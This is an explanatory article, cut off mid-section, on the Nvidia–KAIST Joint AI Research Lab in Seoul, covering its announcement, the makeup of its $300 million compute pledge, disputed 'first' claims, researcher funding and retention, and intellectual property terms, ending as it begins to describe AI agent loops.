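# The Nvidia–KAIST Joint AI Research Lab in Seoul

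## What Nvidia and KAIST announced in July 2026

The Nvidia-KAIST Joint AI Research Lab is a research partnership in Seoul between Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a public research university. Nvidia (2026) announced the lab in a press release on 23 July 2026, and KAIST followed on 24 July, Korean time. The lab will work on agentic AI, in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions such as searches or software calls and reacting to the results. Its researchers are to build such systems for the Korean language and Korean industry. The partners put the collaboration at $300 million over an initial five years.

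Nvidia and KAIST announced the lab on the eve of an AI summit in San Francisco. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, attended the summit with the heads of Samsung Electronics, SK Group and Hyundai Motor Group and the founder of the internet company NAVER. On 24 July Lee shared a stage with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the heads of OpenAI, Broadcom and Anthropic. Nvidia listed the KAIST lab at the top of its dated log of the summit, ahead of much larger commercial deals on data centers and robots.

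Talk of cooperation dates back to at least October 2025. Lee and Huang met on 31 October, and that week Huang named KAIST as a university Nvidia wanted to work with. KAIST responded with a list of areas for joint work: AI chips and memory, robots and other "physical AI", teaching, and research with industry. The list did not include Korean-language models, so the lab's present agenda seems to have developed later.

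### Chips, models and training

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that carries out thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for video games, where every pixel needs similar arithmetic. AI also requires enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, most of which can be done at the same time.

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word. To produce a reply, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody sets by hand.

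Training sets the model's weights. The developer's software feeds the model a stretch of existing text, looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that came next, and computes a penalty, −log p. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this across trillions of tokens for large models. The model learns the grammar, facts and style of its training text. A model trained mostly on English has had far less training in Korean, a gap the lab hopes to work on.

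Anyone may download and run the trained weights of an open model, but developers don't always publish the training data and code. The lab will use Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models, for which Nvidia also publishes datasets and training recipes. A university group can therefore start from a working model and train it further on Korean text, at a small fraction of the cost of training one from scratch.

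### What makes it a joint lab

In the Nvidia–KAIST announcement, "joint lab" covers a host school, a head, a research agenda, funded people and computing. The term has no fixed meaning, and a company and a university can use it for anything from a building full of shared staff to little more than a grant.

The host is KAIST's Kim Jaechul Graduate School of AI, named after the Dongwon Group founder, who donated money for it. KAIST's main campus is in Daejeon, roughly 140 kilometers south of the capital, but the lab will sit with the AI school in Seoul. It may later move to Pangyo, a technology district in Seongnam, just south of Seoul. The lab's head expects his own research group to work at KAIST's Seoul campus in 2026 and 2027 and the school to move to Pangyo in 2028, according to the Computation & Cognition Lab's *Join Us!* page. Construction of the school's Pangyo building began on 26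 February 2026 and is due to finish in February 2028, according to Asia Economy's *Seongnam City Breaks Ground on KAIST Kim Jaecheol Graduate School of AI*. If the building is on time and the lab moves with the school, the lab will spend more than half of its first five years outside Seoul.

The lab's head is Hyunwoo Kim, who was a researcher at Nvidia at the time of the announcement and was about to join the KAIST faculty. 김 (2026), in *KAIST·엔비디아, 'AI 공동연구소' 설립한다* for the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, reported that KAIST had put Kim in charge of setting the lab's research direction and overseeing joint work between KAIST's researchers and Nvidia's research organization. KAIST's *Hyunwoo J Kim* page is about a different professor, who is in the School of Computing and also affiliated with the AI school. In July, Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, called the lab a foundation for AI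 models and agents "built for Korea's industries, language and future". KAIST's president, Bae Choong-sik, described it as the start of a strategic partnership, and Song Chong, dean of the AI school, as a new model of cooperation between universities and industry.

The lab plans to develop Korean-language models and agents based on Nemotron. Nvidia and KAIST plan to fund at least ten KAIST researchers a year and offer each an internship at Nvidia. The lab is to get its computing power from Korean companies that rent out Nvidia hardware under a partnership with Nvidia.

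In the July release, Nvidia did not mention a governing board, a co-director from its own side, or a rule for who owns the results. Such terms may still exist, since companies rarely publish them, but it is unclear how far Nvidia and KAIST will share decisions about the lab.

Nvidia announced plans for two other centers in the same week, so they are easy to confuse with the lab. Both are NVIDIA AI Technology Centers (NVAITCs), the company's name for centers where it does research with universities, institutes and industry.

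One is at Seoul National University. Its planned work covers foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks), faster computing, physical AI and AI for science, along with teaching. 송 (2026) reported the plan on 25 July in *엔비디아, 서울대와 AI 기술센터 설립…피지컬 AI 인재 키운다* and treated the KAIST lab as a separate project.

The other center adds to the confusion because it belongs to KAIST itself, but it is in the mechanical engineering department. Its first goal is a model of human movement, trained on motion data that KAIST's researchers gathered with wearable robots. It has its own leaders at KAIST, professors Jung Kim and Kyoungchul Kong, and a steering committee is to review progress every six months, as 정 (2026) reported in *KAIST-엔비디아, 피지컬 AI 테크놀로지센터 설립*. Its funding is also different. Chung Jin-yong, a visiting professor in the department, told 박 (2026), in *KAIST-엔비디아, "인체동작 파운데이션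 모델 개발"*, that neither side funds the other and each pays for its own research. Chung expected Nvidia's team to have five or six people.

So a news item about "Nvidia's center at KAIST" may be unrelated to the lab in Seoul. For example, by October 2026 KAIST said research with the NVAITC was under way, but it was referring to the mechanical engineers' robotics work.

### From launch to operation

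On 23 July, Nvidia and KAIST announced a plan to create the lab. Nvidia's headline had the partners "launch" it, but the rest of the release described future steps. The lab "will be established" at the AI school, Kim "will serve" as its head upon joining KAIST, the partners "plan" to fund researchers, and the collaboration "is expected to include" the computing. Nvidia also listed its expectations for the collaboration among the release's forward-looking statements, a category in American securities law for predictions that a company does not guarantee. This is routine for a listed company.

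The public record since then is short.

- 23–24 July 2026: Nvidia and then KAIST announce the lab.
- 25–26 July: Nvidia and the two universities give details of the separate technology centers.
- August: Kim is due to take up the KAIST post, going by what KAIST said in July.
- 9 November: Nvidia announces a round of partnerships with the Korean government and large companies at its AI Day conference in Seoul, as reported in CoRRiENTE's *NVIDIAが韓国のAI産業と大規模連携。国産半導体から自動運転・ロボットまで包括的に* (2026).
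- 10 November: Kim briefs reporters in Seoul, and the lab has its first public goal, a release of at least one million Korean-language training samples in 2027.
- Early December: the November briefing still appears to be the latest news of the lab.

*Nvidia, KAIST tackle Korean AI's data shortage* (Jie, 2026), an account of the briefing, identified Kim as an assistant professor at the AI school and head of the lab, so Kim did arrive. It is less clear how much this proves about the lab. In October 2025, Kim was already recruiting students for autumn 2026 on the web page of the Computation & Cognition Lab, Kim's own research group, which is separate from the joint lab. KAIST had evidently settled the appointment long before anyone announced the joint lab, and Kim would presumably have come to Seoul without it.

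Jie called the data release the lab's "first concrete research milestone", but it has not happened yet, and Kim gave no date more specific than 2027. Of the five parts of the July plan, the host school already existed, the head is in post, and the agenda has a first target. Better evidence of a working lab would be the names of the researchers it funds, a record of the computing they have used, or a paper or dataset with the lab's name on it. Four months is a short time to produce any of these, particularly for a university group whose head started in August at the earliest. As of December 2026, the lab can fairly be called "launched", but the evidence doesn't yet show that it is operating.

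### Two claims of being first

Nvidia wrote in its summit log that no global technology company had set up a joint AI lab with a Korean university before this one, a claim absent from the press release. Jie, in The Korea Herald, called it Asia's first joint AI research lab between Nvidia and a university. This second claim covers all of Asia but only Nvidia's labs, so an earlier lab could disprove either claim without disproving the other.

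An earlier center at KAIST casts doubt on Nvidia's claim. On 30 April 2024, KAIST (2024) announced the NAVER-Intel-KAIST AI Joint Research Center, to open on its Daejeon campus. It had everything that the Nvidia lab has. Joung-Ho Kim, a KAIST professor of electrical engineering, and Dong-soo Lee, an executive at Naver Cloud, were to lead it together. About 20 faculty members and 100 graduate students would develop open-source software for Gaudi, Intel's AI chip, with 20 to 30 projects in the first two years. NAVER and Intel would supply the computing, using Gaudi 2 chips on NAVER's cloud. Research was to begin in July 2024, and the term was three years. Intel wanted an alternative to CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use to program GPUs, and Asia Economy's *Naver, Intel, and KAIST AI Joint Research Center Establishment MOU* (2024) presented the center as a counterattack on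 Nvidia.

On an ordinary reading of the words, Nvidia's claim is wrong. It could be defended only on a narrow reading. KAIST and Naver Cloud signed the memorandum, and both directors came from those two institutions, so the center was arguably "between" KAIST and a Korean company, with Intel as a backer. But KAIST wrote in 2024 that Intel was "establishing and supporting" a joint research center at a Korean university for the first time, which is close to the distinction Nvidia claimed two years later. The 2024 accounts also date from the signing, so they show what the partners intended rather than what the center went on to do, but Nvidia's lab was at the same stage when Nvidia called it the first.

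KAIST had run joint centers with Korean companies before Nvidia arrived. In 2021 NAVER and the same graduate school of AI agreed on a three-year joint center with more than 100 researchers and a co-director from each side, according to Asia Economy's *Naver and KAIST Establish AI Joint Research Center*. Cha's *KT-KAIST Establish AI Joint Research Center 'Korea Tech Square'* reported that the telecoms company KT opened another with KAIST in Daejeon in 2022. These cases do not refute the claim, because Nvidia probably did not count either company as a global one.

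The Korea Herald's claim is harder to settle. According to the list 박 gave in July 2026, Nvidia already had technology centers in Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Such centers are meant for joint AI research with universities and other partners. If any of the three has a university partner and counts as a lab, the Herald is wrong, but the list does not give their partners. The one Korean center on the list, which dates from 2021, is with a government research institute, the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information, so it does not contradict the claim. The new centers at Seoul National University and in KAIST's mechanical engineering department do not contradict it either, because Nvidia announced them after the lab.

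Nvidia distinguishes between these categories, which gives the Herald's version some support. In the summit log, it described the technology centers as an addition to the lab. The mechanical engineers at KAIST get advice, technical support and training from Nvidia but no budget, whereas the lab in Seoul is to get paid researchers and a large allotment of computing. "Asia's first university lab that Nvidia funds on this scale" may well be true, but confirming it would require comparing the lab's budget with those of the centers in Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan.

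## What the $300 million consists of

Most of the $300 million is computing. In the July release, Nvidia wrote that the collaboration "is expected to include" compute contributions of $50 million a year over an initial five years, a total of $250 million. Neither partner has itemized the other $50 million or said who pays for any of it.

김 reported that KAIST put the whole $300 million within the initial five years, with computing worth $50 million in each of them. That leaves $50 million, or $10 million a year, for something other than computing. Nvidia attached the five years only to the computing, so its wording alone would also allow the $50 million to be a sixth year of it. The remainder probably includes the money for researchers. The lab plans to fund at least ten people, and $10 million a year would come to $1 million for each of ten, far more than a doctoral student or a postdoc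 costs. Either the lab will fund many more than ten, or the sum also covers other things, such as software licenses, the time of Nvidia's engineers or KAIST's own spending.

No public record shows a binding commitment to any part of the $300 million. Nvidia wrote only of expectations and plans. KAIST was firmer, announcing that researchers will get the computing every year, but it didn't name a provider. By November, news coverage had dropped Nvidia's hedged wording. Jie described the lab as "backed by" the $300 million, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia-KAIST Lab Sets 2027 Goal for Korean AI Training Data* (2026), a summary of the Korea Herald's reporting, described $250 million of computing as "supplied through" Nvidia's Korean cloud partners. Neither article offered evidence that any computing had been delivered. Both partners have stated the total without qualification, but it's hard to hold either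 to it because nobody has said who must provide it.

### Support in the form of computing time

A compute contribution is computing time on AI chips, given instead of money. It is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour. KAIST's researchers will presumably log in to machines in a commercial data center and use them until their allotment runs out, without owning any of the hardware.

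KAIST could use a cash grant of the same size to hire people or rent another company's chips. A hardware donation would leave it with machines after five years, though it would have to house, power and repair them. A purchase discount helps only a university that already has money to spend on chips.

The value of a cash grant is also clear, whereas the value of computing time depends on the hourly price used to calculate it. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found on-demand offers for the H200, an Nvidia chip from 2024, ranging from $2.09 an hour at the cheapest provider to $13.78 at Microsoft. Customers who reserve capacity for months or years usually pay less, and the provider's own cost should be lower still.

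Ten million hours on the B300, one of Nvidia's recent chips, are worth $93 million at Sarı's median on-demand price for November 2026 ($9.32 an hour) and $50 million at the median reserved price ($5.02). If each hour cost the provider $2, a figure assumed here for illustration, the same hours would cost $20 million to supply. A company could honestly use any of the three totals in a press release, and Nvidia and KAIST have not said which kind of price they used.

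### Who might be paying

Companies that Nvidia calls Nvidia Cloud Partners are to supply the hours, but neither Nvidia nor KAIST has named them. NAVER is a plausible candidate because Nvidia calls it a Cloud Partner in announcing a 200-megawatt data center that NAVER is to fill with Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but nothing public ties NAVER to the lab.

In the simplest arrangement, Nvidia buys computing hours from a cloud partner and passes them on to KAIST. Nvidia would then spend money, some of which might come back when the partner orders more chips. The partner might instead give the hours away or sell them cheaply, and Nvidia might compensate it in another way, such as by delivering scarce chips earlier. In that case the donor would in effect be a Korean company. Or Nvidia might already rent capacity from the partner for its own use, as it does from cloud companies elsewhere,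 and hand over hours it doesn't need. Because the figure describes a "$300 million collaboration," it could also include a share paid by KAIST or the Korean government.

Money already flows both ways between Nvidia and its partners. *샌프란시스코서 글로벌 AI 투자 이니셔티브…9500억 달러 반도체 협력* (서, 2026) reported that NAVER secured a $1 billion investment from Nvidia in July 2026, in an agreement that also expands NAVER's supply of GPUs. If NAVER did supply the lab, Nvidia could be NAVER's chip supplier, shareholder and customer at once, and an outsider could not work out the real cost of KAIST's hours from any one payment.

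It is unclear what the contributor gets in return. According to EconoTimes, the lab had not settled its intellectual property terms by November. The terms also affect the contribution's value, because a contributor that provides computing in exchange for rights to the results is partly buying those rights.

### What $50 million buys in a year

At $3 per GPU-hour, $50 million buys about 16.7 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 1,900 GPUs continuously for a year. At $5, it buys 10 million GPU-hours, enough for about 1,140 GPUs.

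Late-2026 prices fall on both sides of that range. For the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a mid-October index of actual rentals at $2.74 an hour and a median advertised price of $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300's implied rental price at $10.85 on 28 November. The other prices in the table are Sarı's medians for November.

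| Chip and type of price | Price per GPU-hour | Hours for $50 million | GPUs running all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, actual rentals | $2.74 | 18.2 million | 2,080 |
| H100, reserved | $3.26 | 15.3 million | 1,750 |
| H100, on demand | $3.92 | 12.8 million | 1,460 |
| B300, reserved | $5.02 | 10.0 million | 1,140 |
| B300, on demand | $9.32 | 5.4 million | 610 |
| B300, implied rent | $10.85 | 4.6 million | 530 |

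Nvidia promised access to its "latest" infrastructure, which suggests the B300 or its successors, and a five-year arrangement is more like a reservation than on-demand rental, so about 1,100 GPUs is a reasonable central guess. A B300 is a little over twice as fast as an H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so at reserved prices B300s provide more computing for the same money, even though it buys fewer chips.

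These figures could be badly out of date within a year. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the H100's rental price at $6.62 an hour in late 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026. On a different index, the price of the B200, a slightly older relative of the B300, rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). After that rise, a commitment fixed in dollars would have bought less than half as many B200 hours, while a commitment to a set number of GPUs would have been unaffected. The partners have published only the dollar figure.

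### Which training runs fit

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak, does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ in an hour. At $3 per H100-hour, the lab's yearly allotment buys about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

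Adapting an existing model would use very little of the year's allotment of GPU-hours. Training a model of 30 billion weights further on 100 billion tokens of Korean text takes 1.8 × 10²² operations, or about 12,500 GPU-hours. With 1,900 GPUs, this would take less than a day and cost under $40,000. Training a model of 8 billion weights from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take about 500,000 GPU-hours, or 3% of the allotment. Training a model of 70 billion weights on the same text would take 4.4 million GPU-hours, or about a quarter of the allotment.

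Real training runs are less efficient. Meta reported 7 million H100 hours for the 70-billion-weight model in its Llama 3.1 family of 2024, and 30.8 million for the largest, which has 405 billion weights. The larger run would take nearly two years of the lab's computing. A different design can require much less computing. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 2.8 million hours on a variant of the H100 for its V3 model, also from 2024, which has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The lab has enough computing for a final run of that size, but not for many of the failed experiments that come before one.

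The lab would not have enough computing power to train the models that leading companies train now. By outside estimates, the largest training runs of 2025 used several times 10²⁶ operations, more than the lab would get in all five years.

This may not matter much, because the lab does not intend to compete there. According to Jie, Hyunwoo Kim said at the November briefing that the lab would work on datasets and on how existing models learn from them, rather than develop another foundation model. Generating data and testing agents also use computing, because a model has to run repeatedly, but the work divides into many small jobs. The allotment looks generous for that kind of research, and the lab could well run short of people before it runs short of GPUs.

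### What other academic researchers get

The Korean government also gives researchers free computing, in much smaller amounts. *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장 산·학·연에 '첫' 지원* (최, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA) offered 480 B300s to startups, smaller companies, universities and research institutes. Each project could get between 8 and 32 chips for 43 days, which makes the largest award about 33,000 GPU-hours and the whole offer about 495,000. At the reserved price for B300s, the KAIST lab's yearly allotment would be about 300 times the largest award and 20 times the whole offer.

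That comparison somewhat favors the lab, because NIPA's offer was a trial before a regular program in 2027, and the agency had already allocated older H200 and B200 chips. Under a separate state program for AI research, Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT company, is to supply clusters of H100s and B300s to Korean researchers from July 2026 to March 2027 (이, 2026, *삼성SDS, 국가 AI 연구 지원 서비스 개시...'B300' GPU 제공*). Nvidia (2025) also announced plans for more than 250,000 of its GPUs in Korea, including an initial 13,000 at NAVER Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao that research institutes and companies will be able to use.

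KAIST's professors can also get access to large clusters through a government program. In 2025 the government chose five consortia to build Korean foundation models, with about 200 billion won (roughly $140 million) of support for each, including GPUs. KAIST faculty were key researchers in four of the five, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST Leads Core Technology Development in 'Generative AI National R&D Program'*. Each consortium's support is worth more than half of the computing the lab expects over five years. But the consortia exist to produce particular models, so a professor who wants to test an unrelated idea can't count on using their GPUs.

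Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GPUs of the H100's generation. It went into full operation in 2025, and researchers across the country apply for time on it. Because B300s are faster, 1,140 of them would have very roughly half of Isambard-AI's raw computing power. That would be a remarkable amount for one university lab, if the hours arrive as described.

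### Whether the gift mainly serves Nvidia

A chip company can use gifts like this one to create demand for its products. Students who spend their doctorates on Nvidia GPUs learn Nvidia's software, write code that runs best on it and take both to their next employer. The cloud partners have a reason to buy more chips. Because the support comes as hours on Nvidia hardware, KAIST can't spend it on a competitor's.

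Chip companies do seem to see university labs as a way to get better software for their chips. Intel backed its 2024 center at KAIST for this reason, and Nvidia, its competitor, has probably considered the same benefit.

The direct effect on sales, however, must be tiny. Some 1,100 GPUs are less than half a percent of the quarter-million that Nvidia plans for Korea. If the lab raises demand, it will do so through the habits and software of the people who work there, which are already mostly based on Nvidia's products. A KAIST group that turned the offer down and applied to NIPA's October program instead would have received B300s, which are also Nvidia GPUs.

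Defenders of such gifts usually argue that universities cannot otherwise do research at this scale. The Korean figures support this for work that a professor chooses freely, since even the largest award in NIPA's trial would cover less than a fifth of the training run from scratch for an 8-billion-weight model. The argument is weaker for research that fits a state-backed consortium, and it will weaken further if universities get a good share of the 13,000 new GPUs.

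Both arguments can be true, but neither explains why the support has to be tied to one company's chips. If Nvidia had given cash, KAIST would probably have spent most of it on Nvidia GPUs, but some groups might have tried other chips. Samsung SDS, for example, is expanding a cloud service built on NPUs, which are chips designed specifically for AI. A student with a cash budget could rent time there to test whether Korean-language models run well without Nvidia.

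## Funding, internships and jobs for Korean researchers

At least ten KAIST researchers a year are to get funding and internships. Nvidia plans to hire "exceptional Korean researchers" for full-time jobs too, and it did not reserve these for KAIST people or those the lab has funded. It also promised "joint appointments" in the subtitle of the July release, but did not explain the term or use it again.

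The partners have not said whether "researcher" means a doctoral student, a postdoc or a professor, or whether ten a year means ten new people each year (fifty over five years) or the same ten throughout. They also have not disclosed the size of the awards, who will choose the recipients, or where the internships will take place.

A joint appointment normally means holding posts at both a university and a company. Sanja Fidler, for example, has run Nvidia's research lab in Toronto while a professor at the University of Toronto. Such professors can keep their students and still earn a company salary, but they have to divide their time and work out which employer owns which idea.

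### How far hiring had got by December 2026

By early December, neither partner had publicly named a funded researcher or announced a joint appointment. But Nvidia had begun recruiting full-time researchers in South Korea and expected the first hires by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes, citing a November Korea Herald report.

Nvidia is also hiring for its own research center in Korea, separate from the KAIST lab. When Jensen Huang arrived in Seoul on 5 June 2026, he told reporters that recruitment had started and that Nvidia would build the center once it had enough staff, as 권 (2026) reported in *엔비디아, 韓 R&D 센터 짓는다…젠슨 황 "이미 인력 채용 중"*. At about the same time, Son, a reporter for DigitalToday, found advertisements for jobs at an Nvidia "AI technology center" in Seoul. Applicants needed a doctorate and at least five years' experience building AI models. Those hired would advise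 Korean universities and companies on foundation models, help them use Nvidia's software, and publish the results. Korean coverage uses both names for the center, but they may not always refer to the same place.

The Investor, a Korean business news site, checked Nvidia's careers page at the end of June and found openings in robot simulation, high-performance computing and automotive software. None was for research on Korean-language models. The Investor cautioned that Nvidia's hiring in Korea had begun before Huang's visit and that the job ads did not confirm any new project.

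By October Nvidia had not chosen a site for the center. *"한국 AI 생태계에 기여"…엔비디아·AMD, 韓 연구거점 구축* (박, 2026) reported that Nvidia was considering Magok in western Seoul, Pangyo, and Songdo in Incheon. Huang had said in June that he expected the center to be in Seoul. If Nvidia picks Pangyo, the center will share a district with KAIST's AI school from 2028, making it easy to work at both.

Huang has since resigned. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said on 13 November that business cooperation would continue and that Nvidia had confirmed its plan to deploy up to 260,000 GPUs in Korea, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (2026). That assurance was about chips, and it is unclear whether his resignation will affect the timing of the research center, which Huang had announced in person.

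### Hyunwoo Kim's route to KAIST

Hyunwoo Kim, who heads the lab, is the best available example of a career that connects Nvidia and KAIST. He graduated from Yonsei University in 2018 with degrees in psychology and computer science, according to Seoul National University's *Hyunwoo Kim*. He did a doctorate in computer science at Seoul National University from March 2019 to August 2023, then moved to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, and later to Nvidia as a postdoctoral researcher. At both Ai2 and Nvidia, he worked with Yejin Choi, a computer scientist known for research on common-sense reasoning.

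Kim studies how language models reason and borrows ideas from research on human thinking, according to Computation & Cognition Lab's *Hyunwoo Kim*. One of his best-known projects, FANToM (2023), tests whether models can keep track of what other people know. The model has to answer questions about who knows what in conversations where some characters leave and come back, missing part of the discussion. Models did much worse than people and often gave inconsistent answers when asked about the same fact in different forms. Kim has also used models to generate dialogues on a large scale, which is closer to the lab's first project.

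It is not clear whether Kim still has a post at Nvidia. He could oversee the lab's joint work with Nvidia's researchers either way. In November, Jie gave only Kim's KAIST titles. Kim may hold one of the "joint appointments", but neither partner has confirmed it.

Kim had arranged to join KAIST by June 2025 and described his time at Nvidia as a gap year, so his return is not evidence that the lab attracts people.

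### Will more researchers stay in Korea?

In July, Kim said the partnership would help Korea "attract and retain top AI scientists". Song Chong, the dean of the AI school, told 김 that he wanted excellent researchers to be able to do world-class work without leaving the country. The argument behind these hopes has four steps:

1. Korea loses AI researchers to other countries.
2. They leave for computing, pay and colleagues.
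3. The lab will supply these in Korea.
4. So more of them will stay.

The available figures do show a loss. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 put Korea's net outflow at 0.36 AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2024. The Bank of Korea estimated in December 2025 that about 11,000 Korean AI specialists, 16% of the total, were working abroad. Both estimates use LinkedIn data, and Koreans who want to work for foreign employers are probably more likely to have a profile, so the true rate may be lower. Research scientists, the group the lab wants to keep, are only a small part of the AI workers counted, and their rate could be quite different.

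Pay is clearly one reason for leaving. In another Bank of Korea survey, published in November 2025, about 43% of scientists and engineers working in Korea were considering a move abroad within three years. Two-thirds of them cited money, and 61% cited the research environment and professional networks. The bank's December study found that AI skills raised a worker's pay by about 6% in Korea, compared with 25% in the United States. The University of Illinois Research Park's listing for a US job at Nvidia, *Senior Research Scientist, System Software and I/O Architecture*, gives base salaries from $192,000 to $356,500, depending on seniority, plus shares.

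There is less evidence about computing. In the column *연구가 깊어지는 곳에 인재가 모인다*, 김 (2026) argued that a country can buy more computing and data, but people will not stay without an environment that challenges them. The columnist, Kee-Eung Kim, is a professor at the same KAIST school and directs the National AI Research Lab, a government-funded consortium of four universities. He has a stake in this view because the consortium's purpose is to build such an environment. But the survey results fit it fairly well, since researchers named networks almost as often as money.

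If the promised GPU-hours arrive, the joint lab's researchers will have far more computing power than most academics. The lab could pay doctoral students generous stipends but is unlikely to match senior salaries in California. Nvidia's full-time jobs in Korea might come closer, but the company has not published what they pay. Funded researchers will get to know people at Nvidia, though the lab's group may be small. Kee-Eung Kim's consortium already brings together 45 professors' labs, more than 200 graduate students and 19 professors from abroad.

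The last step is the weakest because the internships could work against it. An internship at a foreign company gives a student experience and contacts, and often leads to a job offer. Hyunwoo Kim interned at Ai2 as a student and later took a job there. The effect would depend a good deal on whether Nvidia's interns go to California or to an office in Seoul.

Vision and Learning Lab's *People* lists members and graduates of the group where Kim did his doctorate, and gives a rough idea of where such students go. It names a later employer for nine people who finished doctorates between 2020 and 2025. Three of them, including Kim, took jobs in the United States, and two became professors at other universities in Seoul. Nine people from one group are too few to establish a national rate, and Kim has since returned. If a third of the lab's researchers would otherwise leave and the program cut this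 to a fifth, it would keep one or two more people out of every ten. That would hardly change the national figures, although one extra professor can train dozens of students over a career.

To find out whether the program works, KAIST would have to follow the funded researchers for several years after they finish and compare them with similar graduates who did not get funding. Counting only those who stayed would credit the lab with keeping people who never meant to leave.

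### The program as a recruiting channel

The plan can also be read as a way for Nvidia to recruit. The company would fund promising researchers, watch them work during an internship, and then could offer the best of them jobs. Many companies use internships this way, and Nvidia has openly said it wants to hire in Korea.

Nvidia also has commercial reasons for working with universities. It advertised a job at its AI technology center in Korea as "driving the adoption of NVIDIA's platform" through research written jointly with academics. The advertisement shows that Nvidia sees joint papers partly as a way to win users, though the KAIST lab may work differently.

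Universities can suffer when companies hire their AI staff. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. Students from the affected universities later founded fewer AI startups and raised less money for them. The effect was clearest when the departing professors were tenured or specialized in deep learning, the method behind today's language models. Gofman and Jin favor the explanation that the students had learned less about AI. The findings are less relevant to students who take jobs after graduating, as universities train many of them to do. They would apply more directly if Nvidia hired KAIST's faculty, and an employer that asks for a doctorate and five years' experience will be considering people roughly as senior as faculty.

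A research partnership in Pittsburgh led to mass hiring from a university. In February 2015 the taxi company Uber announced a partnership on self-driving cars with Carnegie Mellon University. Within a few months it had hired about 40 people from the university's National Robotics Engineering Center, including some of the center's leading scientists. Uber gave the university $5.5 million that September for a professorship and fellowships, but the center had to rebuild much of its staff.

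The best reply to this criticism is that a job nearby differs from a job abroad, and the Pittsburgh case supports it. Uber's new employees stayed in the city, and some later helped found two other self-driving companies there, Argo AI and Aurora. Similarly, a researcher who joins Nvidia in Seoul can still teach a course, advise a Korean startup or move to NAVER a few years later. A job's location may matter more than the employer's nationality. For example, one graduate on the Seoul National University list works for LG, a Korean company, but in Michigan.

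This reply works better for Korea than for KAIST. The university's students lose a professor who leaves for an Nvidia office across town just as they lose one who leaves for California, unless a joint appointment lets the professor keep teaching. Korean companies would also have to compete with Nvidia for experienced staff. 박 reported that AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, also plans to open an AI research center in Korea and hire hundreds of researchers over several years. That could raise salaries and give researchers a reason to stay in Korea, but it would make it harder for universities to keep them.

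The program could both reduce emigration and take researchers away from Korean universities. Which effect is larger will depend on how many people Nvidia hires, how senior they are and whether they keep a university post.

### Who owns and publishes the results

An intellectual property (IP) agreement settles who owns the inventions, software and data that come out of a joint lab, and who may use them. Universities usually own what their employees invent, while the sponsor gets a license. The license may be exclusive, so that only the sponsor can use the results, or non-exclusive, so that others can use them too. A common compromise is a right of first negotiation, under which the university must offer the sponsor a license before it talks to other companies.

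Publication terms determine how soon researchers can share their work. Sponsors often ask to see a paper before submission so that they can remove confidential information or apply for a patent. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences with fixed deadlines, so a two-month delay can make them miss one and hold up the paper for several months. A doctoral student could graduate later as a result, or another group could publish the same idea first.

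The internships make ownership of research at the KAIST lab more complicated, because companies usually claim what their interns produce. A student might start a project at KAIST, continue it at Nvidia over the summer and finish it back in Seoul. Without a clear rule, it would be hard to tell which parts the student could publish, reuse in a thesis or take to a startup.

The University of California, Berkeley, made an unusually well-documented agreement of this kind in 1998. Novartis, a Swiss drug and agriculture company, promised Berkeley's plant biology department $25 million over five years. In return, Novartis got the first right to negotiate licenses on about a third of the department's discoveries, including some from publicly funded research. It also got two of the five seats on the committee that distributed the money. Critics feared that the company would steer the department's research.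 An outside review led by the sociologist Lawrence Busch concluded in 2004 that the deal had done little of the harm critics predicted and brought few of the benefits supporters hoped for.

KAIST researchers can combine the lab's GPU-hours with government grants and government GPUs. If Nvidia gets rights to all work that uses its computing, those rights could cover research that Korean taxpayers mostly paid for. This is much less of a concern if Nvidia gets rights only to projects that the lab funds in full.

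The lab's IP terms were still unsettled on 10 November, and neither partner appears to have published any since. Nvidia seems willing to allow a fair amount of openness. It expects staff at its Korean technology center to publish, and Kim wants other Korean developers to be able to use the lab's datasets and training methods. But his remarks did not cover patents or the industry-specific agents the lab hopes to build. A company that supplies its own data for such an agent will probably want tighter terms, and the lab has not settled its industry partnerships either.

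## Building AI agents that work in Korean

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software that can act. It has four parts: the model, a set of tools (programs such as a search engine or a booking system), a context (all the text the model reads at each step) and a control program that runs the loop. At step t, the control program passes the context cₜ to the model, which writes an action aₜ. If the action is a tool call, the control program runs the tool, collects the result oₜ, known as the observation, and adds both to the context:

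cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + aₜ + oₜ

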